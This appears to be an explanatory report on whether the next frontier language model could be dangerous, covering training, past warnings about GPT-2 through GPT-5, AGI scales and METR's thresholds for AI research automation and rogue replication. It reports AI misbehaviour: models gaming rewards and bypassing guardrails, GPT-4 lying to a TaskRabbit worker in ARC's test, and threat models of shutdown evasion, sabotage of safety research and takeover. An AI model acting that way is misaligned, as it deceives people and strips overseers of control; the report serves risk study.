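# Could the Next Large Language Model Be Dangerous? Thresholds, Tests and Forecasts

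## What is being asked about the next model?

A large language model is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text and other data to predict and produce text. Its developer then trains it further to answer questions, reason and act. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and a few companies build them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, people have asked whether each coming model might be the first capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and by late 2026 they included some of the people building the models.

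### How a frontier model is made

A large language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections that each have a numerical strength, or weight. Its abilities come from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake, not from code that programmers write by hand. What it has learned is stored in the weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

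Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, divide the work into stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. Then comes pretraining, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. For text, it is an exercise in prediction. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the algorithm shifts the weights so that the token that really came next would have had a higher probability. The standard measure of error is the cross-entropy loss:

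L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token *i*, given all the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the power L, which puts the same quantity on another scale. If a model has a perplexity of 8, its predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

Pretraining produces a "base model", which has absorbed a great deal but is not yet much use as an assistant. Post-training turns it into one, partly by having it imitate good examples. For the newest models, a larger part of post-training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task and receives a score, and its weights are adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may reflect what human raters prefer or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the answer. Developers also use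 reinforcement learning to train models to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer.

A known weakness of reinforcement learning is that it rewards whatever passes the check, even if the model cheated. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more capable models get better at gaming their rewards, which can include bypassing safety guardrails when cheating brings a higher score.

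As the last step before use, developers connect the model to other software, which they call scaffolding. A web browser, a memory and control of a computer turn a model that answers questions into an agent, which can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. The same weights can do much more with good tools than without them, so a question about the next model has to cover the model with good tools attached.

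### What separates one generation from the next

A new generation is a frontier model that is clearly more capable than its developer's last. Version numbers are a poor guide to how much more capable a model is. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports the length of software task that Claude models complete in half of their attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Claude Opus 3 managed four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached twelve hours a year after that. Task length grew 180-fold while the version number went from 3 to 4.6.

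Such gains come from four things: more computing power, better algorithms, more data and longer reasoning. Computing power is the main reason why building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Developers increasingly add artificial examples to the data people have written. A model that can use more computation on a problem before answering will solve harder problems. Big new ideas are rare. Anthropic says most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again.

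There is some disagreement about which of the four contributes most. Bengio and colleagues found that since January 2025 the gains had come increasingly from post-training and longer reasoning, although bigger pretraining runs still helped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many later techniques are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that pretraining has already created. Both can be right if pretraining sets the limit on a model's ability and later methods determine how much of that ability appears. In that case, a jump in ability can come from a new base model or from better training and tools on top of an old one, and someone who watches only for large new pretraining runs will miss the second kind.

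Pachocki wants developers to compare perplexity openly and build shared safety standards on it. He released OpenAI's internal figures as a start, although they show competitors where the company stands. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, welcomed perplexity as a good candidate for one measure to use in such standards. Perplexity has a clear limit here, because a lower figure shows that a model predicts better but not what new things it can do.

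### The question, and four claims inside it

The question is how likely a model now in training, or its successor, is to have abilities that could cause a catastrophe if safeguards failed.

"A model now in training, or its successor" means the next one or two generations, which are months or perhaps a year or two away. It could be any leading developer's model. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes a passage by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. "If safeguards failed" limits the question to what the model could do without the filters, refusals and monitoring that normally restrict how its abilities are used.

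Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. That is a good reason not to give a single probability of disaster, but a weaker reason not to estimate the chance that a model will have a particular ability. Developers can influence a model's abilities too, by removing dangerous material from the training data or by not training the model. Once training is over, though, later decisions about safeguards don't change what the model is able to do.

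People who call the next model "dangerous" may mean any of four things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

They may mean that the model is general, in that it can do many kinds of task. Frontier models have been general in this loose sense for years. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means something stronger, an AI that matches people across most mental tasks, though definitions vary. Generality and danger are separate properties. A narrow program that designed pathogens well would be dangerous, while a model that was mediocre at everything would be general and fairly harmless. Real models also have uneven abilities. Bengio and colleagues describe systems that answered expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture.

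People who call a model dangerous may mean that it has a particular ability that could enable a catastrophe. This is the sense meant in the title of this report. Testing does not always settle whether a model has such an ability. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, though the tests had not shown that they would.

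A third meaning is that the model has harmful tendencies and, left to act on its own, would do things its developers never wanted. Alignment is the effort to prevent this. A model can be capable of great harm without having these tendencies, as a well-behaved chemist is, while others may have them but be too weak to do much damage.

The last claim is a prediction that harm will actually occur. Harm requires an opportunity and a failure of safeguards, and often physical resources too. Someone with perfect instructions for a weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and Bengio and colleagues say it is still difficult to judge how much such barriers hold people back.

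Leaving aside catastrophes that don't require a dangerous ability, the chance that a model causes a catastrophe is the chance that it has the ability multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does. Suppose, for illustration, that the first chance is one in two and the second is one in fifty. The chance of a catastrophe is then one in a hundred. Two people who give estimates of 50 per cent and 1 per cent may therefore agree about the risk, because one is estimating the chance that the model has the ability and the other the chance that it causes a catastrophe.

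The best-known estimates in this debate are of the last kind. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance of extinction caused by AI. These estimates cover many future models and everything that might go wrong with them, so they can't be used to work out the chance that the next model has a given ability.

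### Misuse and loss of control

There are two broad routes from an ability to a catastrophe. (Other harms of AI, such as lost jobs or dependence on chatbots, are real enough but belong to a different inquiry.)

Misuse is when a person uses a model's skills to cause harm. The usual examples are biological weapons and cyberattacks on the systems a country depends on, both of which have so far required rare expertise. The skills that enable misuse are often the same ones that make a model useful. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a cyber-defence effort, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, by Anthropic's count, so many that patching them became the bottleneck. An attacker could use the same list to break in. Protection against misuse therefore depends largely on controlling who gets access and for what purpose.

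Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. This can happen without any person intending harm. In the usual account, reinforcement learning rewards something slightly different from what the developer wanted, and the model learns to pursue it. If the model can also deceive its overseers, copy itself to other computers and resist being shut down, the developer may notice too late to correct it. This route requires a model that is inclined to act this way as well as able to, whereas misuse can happen without that inclination.

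On evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the abilities for loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas. That judgement is now a year old. In November 2026, people familiar with the strongest internal models told Mills that these were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because getting around a test's restrictions takes much less ability than a model would need to survive in the outside world while its developer and several governments tried to shut it down. Mills's article also gives no test results that an outsider could check, and its sources are anonymous, though there are more than two dozen of them.

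AI that improves AI is better understood as something that would make the other two routes arrive sooner, and loss of control harder to reverse, than as a third route, though it is often presented as one. Companies use the term for it, recursive self-improvement, loosely. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explains that some count any help from AI in improving models, while others mean AI doing the whole job on its own. AI has helped in the first sense for years, since engineers use each generation of models to write code for the next. Anthropic warns that if models build their successors on their own, the rare misbehaviour of present models could compound, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control.

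### Why the danger can begin before release

Most dangers other than misuse by the public can arise before a model is released. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines internal deployment as the use of AI systems within the companies that develop them, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the most advanced systems are often used there first. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, and for part of the year the company's staff had used Mythos Preview before outsiders could.

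Several things can go wrong at this stage. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the company's filters. Insiders could use it for their own ends without anyone outside the company noticing. A misaligned model used inside an AI company would be working on systems its developers need to be able to trust, including the next model. Some of this has already happened. Mills attributes several of the industry's most shocking safety incidents to unreleased models, including the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

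Outsiders see little of how developers use their models internally. In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* found that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent, although in most of the more than twenty legal texts it examined, the word "deploy" could be read to include internal use. A year later, rules in California, New York and the European Union called for some reporting to regulators, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) still concluded that policymakers and the public lacked the information to measure the risks well. Release is therefore a bad time to start asking whether a model is dangerous, because its developer may already have been using it for months.

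### Where things stand in December 2026

The strongest publicly available models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. An Anthropic mathematician used a stronger, unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been unsolved for more than 150 years. According to Mills, both Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, though none that far surpasses human intellect in virtually every field. So part of the question about the "next" model concerns systems that already exist, at least at these two companies.

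Many employees doubt that these models can be released safely, and some think the companies should stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company has delayed pretraining its next model until January. Amodei still thinks halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, but he wants the industry to slow down because he thinks AI is overtaking people in one domain after another, which makes every trade-off sharper.

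Axios reports a cynical reading of these warnings, which is that frightening talk is good marketing. Hubinger spoke publicly of extinction weeks before Anthropic began selling its shares on the stock market, and some people took the warning for a calculated sales pitch. A developer gains from a reputation for building powerful things. But the employees who spoke to Mills also said they feared their executives would choose profit over safety, which is hard to explain as advertising.

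## What was said of earlier models, and what happened?

Warnings about large language models go back to 2019. OpenAI has since released GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5, and none of them caused a catastrophe. How reassuring that is depends partly on what people had warned of, and the actual warnings were often milder than later accounts of them.

### GPT-2: a precaution against fake text

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on eight million web pages. It could continue an opening passage for a page or more in coherent English, though it sometimes described impossible things, such as fires burning under water. At first OpenAI published only a much smaller version. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) explains that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate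 abuse, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up their passwords).

These harms are real but not catastrophic. The company also had doubts about its decision and called it an experiment. Amodei, then at OpenAI, co-wrote the announcement with six others. Judging by *OpenAI*, an article in The Gradient that urged the company to publish the model, the phrase "too dangerous to release" came from the press coverage.

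OpenAI released larger versions in steps over nine months while outside researchers studied the full one. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain it to write propaganda. People surveyed by Cornell researchers rated the credibility of the full model's output 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for a version half its size. When OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and added that it could not be aware of every threat.

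MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers called withholding the model a smart precaution, while others called it a publicity stunt. Vanya Cohen, who had recreated the model independently, argued that withholding it did more to slow work on countermeasures than to stop copying. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the decision as a rehearsal. He said the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and someone had to create them if none existed.

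### GPT-3: the argument from scale

GPT-3 followed in May 2020 and was more than a hundred times larger. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability nobody had designed into it. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2020) argued that ordinary neural networks might reach human-level intelligence if developers made them big enough and trained them on enough varied data.

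The reasoning starts from what prediction requires. A model that predicts text improves at first by learning spelling and grammar. Once it has those, it can improve further only by getting harder things right, such as whether ice cream melts in a freezer. If its error keeps falling, it must be picking up knowledge and reasoning, whether or not anyone planned that. And the error was falling on schedule, along a curve that OpenAI's researchers had fitted:

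L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here L is the cross-entropy loss and C is the computation used in training, in petaflop/s-days (one is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day). GPT-3 took about 3,640 of these, which gives a loss of 1.73, or a perplexity of about 5.7. A thousand times more computation would lower the loss to 1.24 and the perplexity to about 3.5. Gwern could calculate this drop, but he said he didn't know what new abilities it would bring and knew of nobody who did.

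*Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020) predicted that projects to build models a hundred times larger than GPT-3 would begin within months. GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5 million in computing, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development, so they could already afford such a model. The essay suggested that a model a thousand times larger might plausibly outdo people across much of the economy, but allowed that progress might stall instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years that superhuman AI could destroy humanity, also hedged. According to *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a sceptical essay from before GPT-4, he thought that some future GPT plus "a few other things" could lead to existentially dangerous AI.

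Most people were less impressed. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, which Gwern wrote two years later, recalls "much scoffing" at the GPT-3 paper and a consensus that it was a disappointment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the hype "way too much", a remark quoted in *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2021) predicted that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* suggests that such models mostly interpolate between examples they have seen. It expresses doubt that such a model could read about pendulums and work out that the timing of the swing depends on the length of the string, not the weight on the end.

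GPT-3 did no catastrophic harm, and the forecast of giant projects within months was wrong, since GPT-4 came almost three years later. But the sceptics were much further off about abilities. A successor of these models has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Reinforcement learning and better tools were partly responsible, so this record is stronger evidence for the expectation that abilities would keep rising than for the claim that size alone would be enough.

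### GPT-4: could a model copy itself?

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit run by Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models. ARC wanted to know whether GPT-4 could replicate autonomously, that is, make money, rent computers, set up copies of itself and become hard to shut down.

A simple program let the model run commands on a cloud server, reason in writing and hand subtasks to new copies of itself. The prompt gave the model the goal of gaining power. Researchers first asked it for plans and judged whether the plans could work. Then they took it through the individual steps, ran the commands it chose and gave it the results. When it failed, they sometimes corrected a mistake to see how much further it would get. Researchers or volunteers played the victims of phishing attacks.

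In one famous episode, GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, and messaged a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit for help. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal this and replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher was copying the messages back and forth by hand, so the episode showed that GPT-4 could produce a useful lie, but not that it could carry out the whole task alone.

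ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself, but the test had two large gaps. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further) for the task, and it had access only to a somewhat weaker version than the one the public received. The final version could process more text at once and was better at solving problems.

The same team, later renamed METR, published a fuller study that year, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). They built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave each twelve tasks. They chose tasks that any system capable of replicating in the real world should mostly be able to do. The easiest was finding a password in a file system, and one of the hardest was stealing a volunteer student's university login by phishing.

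The agents succeeded in nine of the 48 attempts, all on the four easiest tasks. On the phishing task, one GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions. It researched someone else with the target's name, built an unconvincing login page and got stuck in a loop while signing up for web hosting. The Claude agent was told to make sure its own program would restart after a crash, but it wrote a command that would have shut the program down.

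Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from able to replicate. They did not extend that conclusion to the next generation of models, which might have, for example, a hundred times the effective computing power. They thought the tests gave no good assurance about such a model unless someone also tested it partway through pretraining. Two findings supported this caution. OpenAI had trained the released GPT-4 to be more helpful and less harmful, without aiming to improve replication, and it still completed three more tasks than the early version in the same kind of agent. Some failures were also close to successes. None of the four agents managed to count the dogs in a picture, yet a reader of the study, who fed back only the error messages, got ChatGPT to write a program that did.

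ARC's test itself alarmed some people. One critic compared it to spraying a new strain of Ebola around an airport to see whether a pandemic followed. Christiano replied that testing GPT-4 was much less likely to lead to an AI takeover than deploying it, and that deploying it was less likely to do so than training GPT-5. He saw "a much larger risk from underestimating model capabilities and walking into danger" than from an accident during testing. His argument has force, because thousands of less careful users were about to get the same model with no researcher checking each step. But it ranks the three risks without giving probabilities, so all three could be tiny.

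### The call for a pause

The best-known warning of that spring was the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. The letter has gathered 31,810 signatures. The Decoder reported that the signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models.

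The letter warned that advanced AI systems "can pose profound risks" and said developers should build powerful ones "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive", which puts the burden of proof on the developer. It did not predict that GPT-5 would be catastrophic.

The letter cited *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper that Microsoft researchers had published the same month, as evidence that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". The researchers had tried an early version of GPT-4 on problems from mathematics, law, medicine and programming, and suggested that it could reasonably be viewed as an early and incomplete AGI. Their claim was about how many things GPT-4 could do. Showing that it was dangerous would require a further argument about what harm it could do, and ARC's results were evidence against danger, at least from replication.

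Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs and thought that building a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. In IEEE Spectrum's *The AI Apocalypse*, a scorecard of 22 experts' public positions in 2023, he is at one extreme, taking GPT-4 as a clear sign that AGI was near. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought AGI was no closer than it had been 30 years earlier, is at the other. Even Yudkowsky did not say which model would be fatal. He thought that nobody could calculate this in advance, and that a laboratory might cross a critical line without noticing.

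Christiano did give a number that spring, a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die. Bove (2023), in *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*, makes clear that he was talking about advanced AI in general. He expected the danger to come after society had deployed AI everywhere, and not from one model striking out of the blue. In the same article the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Meta, calls the idea of AI developing uncontrollable abilities overnight "utterly impossible". (Whether abilities can jump like that is a separate dispute, and Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about it too.)

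No laboratory paused. In the two years after the six months ended, several companies released models stronger than GPT-4 without a catastrophe.

### GPT-5: a disappointing launch

For more than two years before OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, people had used its name to mean the next major advance in AI. Altman raised expectations further by comparing the model to a PhD-level expert in any subject. Many users found it underwhelming, and some missed the older GPT-4o so much that OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. Commentators took the launch as a sign that progress was slowing.

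GPT-5 was a letdown because OpenAI had already released a series of stronger models after GPT-4 under other names, including the reasoning models o1 and o3. The improvement since GPT-4 was large, but users had already received most of it through those releases. GPT-5 was close to the existing trend in METR's measurements.

At the same launch, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as highly capable in biology and switched on extra safeguards, because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice cause severe harm. How exciting a model is to use is therefore a bad measure of how dangerous it might be, since many customers saw this one as a minor upgrade even though it was among the first that OpenAI released under its stronger precautions against biological weapons.

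### Were these false alarms?

A natural objection to any warning about the next model is that people raised the alarm over GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5, nothing terrible happened, and so the next alarm deserves little attention. Some people who discussed ARC's test in 2023 anticipated this objection and listed raising too many false alarms among the dangers of testing.

None of the nine warnings above is a prediction that a particular model will be dangerous. The objection would be strong if people had made that prediction four times and been wrong. Eight of the warnings amount to "we cannot exclude it" or something weaker: OpenAI's on GPT-2, the two essays on scale, Yudkowsky's early remark about a future GPT, the replication study, Christiano's ranking, the pause letter, and OpenAI's precaution over GPT-5. In the ninth, from 2023, Yudkowsky confidently predicts disaster from superhuman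 AI, but not from any numbered model. The phrase newspapers used about GPT-2 came closest to a flat claim. These are only the prominent warnings, and plenty of people online were surely less careful.

If no harm occurs, that does not refute a warning that danger cannot be excluded, so anyone could repeat the warning about every new model without being proved wrong. It is informative only if the people giving it have tried to exclude the danger, and its value depends on how far they got. The wording of these warnings stayed much the same, but the grounds for them grew more serious. In 2023 Kinniment and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that casual users could get the existing models anywhere near replication, and their doubt was about the next generation. In 2025 OpenAI could not exclude a danger in the model it was about to release. The harm in question had also changed, from spam in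 2019 to biological weapons.

The quiet years still count for something, and a small calculation shows how much. Suppose one view holds that each new generation has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and another holds that the chance is 20%. Give each view half the weight to begin with. The chance of getting through four generations without a catastrophe is 0.99⁴ = 0.96 on the first view and 0.80⁴ = 0.41 on the second. By Bayes' rule, which shifts weight towards whichever view made the observed outcome more likely, the 20% view now keeps

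0.41 / (0.41 + 0.96) ≈ 0.30

or about 30% of the weight. The combined chance of a catastrophe in the fifth generation falls from 10.5% to 6.7%. That is a real reduction, but someone who took the 20% view seriously at the start should not have dropped it by now. It would take fourteen quiet generations to push its weight below 5%.

Both views still give the safety record of earlier models too much weight, because they assume that every generation has the same chance of causing harm. GPT-2 could not have replicated itself or designed a pathogen, so its harmlessness was to be expected and is no evidence about a far more capable model. The safe release of a series of increasingly capable models shows only that models up to the level of the latest one can be released safely.

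We can replace the 20% view with one in which the chance of catastrophe rises with ability: zero for GPT-2 and GPT-3, 0.1% for GPT-4, 1% for GPT-5 and 20% for the model after that. On this view, the chance of four generations without a catastrophe is 0.999 × 0.99 = 0.989, slightly higher than the 0.96 on the steady 1% view. If the two views start with equal weights, the rising view ends up with 51%, so four generations without a catastrophe do not reduce the estimate for the fifth.

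An obvious weakness of the rising view is that its holders can always say the steep part of the curve will come with the next model. The objection is right that someone who says this after every uneventful release deserves to lose credibility. To avoid that, they would have to say beforehand which abilities would make a model dangerous, and then check whether new models have them.

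## What would count as dangerous general capability?

There are two common ways to define in advance what would make a model dangerous. One is to measure how general its abilities are, on the assumption that a model able to do most of what people can do could also do most of the harm they can. The other is to list particular harmful acts and ask whether the model could carry them out or help someone else do so. The two methods can lead to very different conclusions about the same model, and when they do, the list of harmful acts is the better guide.

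### Measuring generality

The best-known scale comes from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper better known as "Levels of AGI", rate performance and generality separately, because a model that attempts everything but often gets it wrong falls short of what people mean by AGI. Their scale has five levels of performance above ordinary software:

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
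- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

A model is compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English prose is judged against that of fluent, literate people. A system counts as general at a given level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, was superhuman but narrow. In September 2023, ChatGPT was competent at short essays and simple code, but only "Emerging AGI" overall. No public system had yet reached "Competent AGI", the level closest to most earlier ideas of AGI.

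The scale comes with no list of tasks, so it can't settle whether a model has since reached that level. Morris and colleagues also declined to say what share of tasks counts as "most", though they guessed it would be very high and probably below 100%. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports another criticism, by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, that the scale has no category between "narrow" and "general".

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues supplied the missing tasks in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their test draws on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test results. It covers ten abilities, each worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

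| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 improved most on reasoning, mathematics and hearing. It scored zero on storing long-term memories, because it could not keep learning from experience and had to relearn the context each time. Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only these two models in August 2026, so the 57% score describes a model that is now sixteen months old.

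Google DeepMind has since moved away from single grades. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing models on ten mental faculties and comparing the results with those of a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. The resulting profile would show what share of those people a model beats on each faculty. The paper gives profiles only for hypothetical systems, because good tests of attention, learning, social cognition and a model's knowledge of its own thinking are still largely missing.

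AGI has so many definitions that it is easy to find one that gives the answer you want. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* declared AGI reached by the consultancy's own criteria. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) checked whether five families of definition support the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the family based on task performance did.

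### Asking what a model could do

The evaluator METR, which grew out of the team that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself, judges danger by looking at particular abilities. It concentrated on two in its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

The ability METR calls AI R&D automation means speeding up AI researchers by more than ten times, compared with researchers who have no AI help, or otherwise setting off a rapid "intelligence explosion", in which AI quickly makes AI far more capable. Ten times is a demanding figure. Suppose AI does a fraction *f* of the researchers' work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace. The speed-up is then

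1 / (1 − *f*)

If AI does 80% of the work, researchers go five times faster, and to go more than ten times faster, they need AI to do more than 90%. METR points out that reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code in detail probably takes more than a tenth of the time it takes to write, at least in some areas. A laboratory that passed the tenfold threshold would therefore have largely stopped checking the AI's work, so passing it would also mean losing oversight.

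METR's other concern is rogue replication, a model's ability to acquire and keep the resources it needs to run independently of people, and to evade shutdown. The model would have to do this while fraud investigators and the police tried to stop it.

METR calls these abilities precursors of an AI takeover, in which AI disempowers the world's governments and perhaps kills most people. It tests for precursors because the abilities needed for a takeover seemed far off in 2025, and testing for them would have shown little. Each precursor would make a takeover much more plausible. Automated research could produce far more capable systems before anyone understood the current ones, and replication would take away the developer's simplest remedy, turning the model off. If a model has neither ability, METR thinks the risk of takeover is probably low. Even a model that could replicate might never try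 to take over, or people might track it down and stop it.

METR also allows for takeover without either precursor. A model working inside an AI company could corrupt safety research or tamper with tests without leaving the company's computers. METR looked at such sabotage when it evaluated GPT-5 but left most of it out three months later because it had found it hard to decide which kinds to cover. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR now proposes to examine whether a developer's internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught. The answer depends on the company's monitoring as much as on the model, so the same model could pass at one company and fail at another.

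The remaining abilities on most lists concern misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Pandemic AI" as an AI that can engineer and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI" as one that can plan and carry out complex attacks on infrastructure such as power grids. Both definitions require the AI to do the whole job, but a model could be dangerous well before that if it supplied the one part that a would-be attacker lacked. The useful comparison for misuse is therefore between what people can do with the model and what they can do without it.

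Even Hendrycks and colleagues, who wrote the most detailed definition of AGI, say that these dangerous kinds of AI "can arrive before or after AGI". *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) advises governments to ignore the AGI threshold, because a system might threaten national security even if its inability to fold clothes keeps it from counting as AGI. It recommends watching instead for advanced cyberattack skills, expert virology and fully autonomous AI research.

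### Why the two kinds of test disagree

One reason is that the AGI Score stops at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a model that did original research in the subject could score no higher. The same is true of knowledge and reasoning. A model would score 45, well below GPT-5, if it had full marks in those three abilities and in reading and writing, half marks for working memory and zero for everything else. Such a model might be the best designer of pathogens in the world, but its score would not reflect that.

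Something similar has already happened with another test. In spring 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported how two leading models, both since replaced by newer ones, coped with unfamiliar environments over many steps. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Yet by May, Claude models were writing most of Anthropic's new code. Anyone relying on the ARC-AGI-3 score for warning would have missed this large change in how a leading laboratory worked.

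Conversely, a model with broad abilities may be too unreliable to do much harm. METR observed in 2025 that agents could solve many hard, hour-long programming tasks but make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. Small error rates compound over a long plan. If a plan has fifty steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, chance of success. At 99% per step, the chance is about 61%.

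Unreliability is a better defence against loss of control than against misuse, because the consequences of failure differ. Someone using a model to look for a software flaw can fail repeatedly in private. If each attempt independently has an 8% chance of success, fifty attempts have a 98% chance of at least one success. A model trying to escape from its developer, however, may be caught at its first mistake.

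Uneven abilities are a problem for any single score. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a model could score 90% and still be badly impaired if it stored no long-term memories. Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) shows how much the overall score depends on the method of averaging. The ordinary average of GPT-5's ten scores is 58% in his figures, but high scores can offset low ones in that average. The geometric mean, the tenth root of the scores' product, is 16% because low scores reduce it more. His preferred measure, which combines a range of averages, gives 24%.

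Even the 16% is partly arbitrary. A true geometric mean would be zero, because it multiplies the ten scores together and one of them is zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing the zero with a millionth of full marks. If he had used a hundredth, the same scores would have given about 39%.

A single number used to describe models fairly well. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treated models like people taking a set of tests and looked for the single underlying score that best explained the differences between them. Across four benchmarks, that score accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The later figure is based on only four models, so the size of the fall is uncertain. It is still above the 40 to 60% typical of human tests, so a general score is informative about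 how a model will do on ordinary benchmarks, but none of the four benchmarks measured a dangerous ability.

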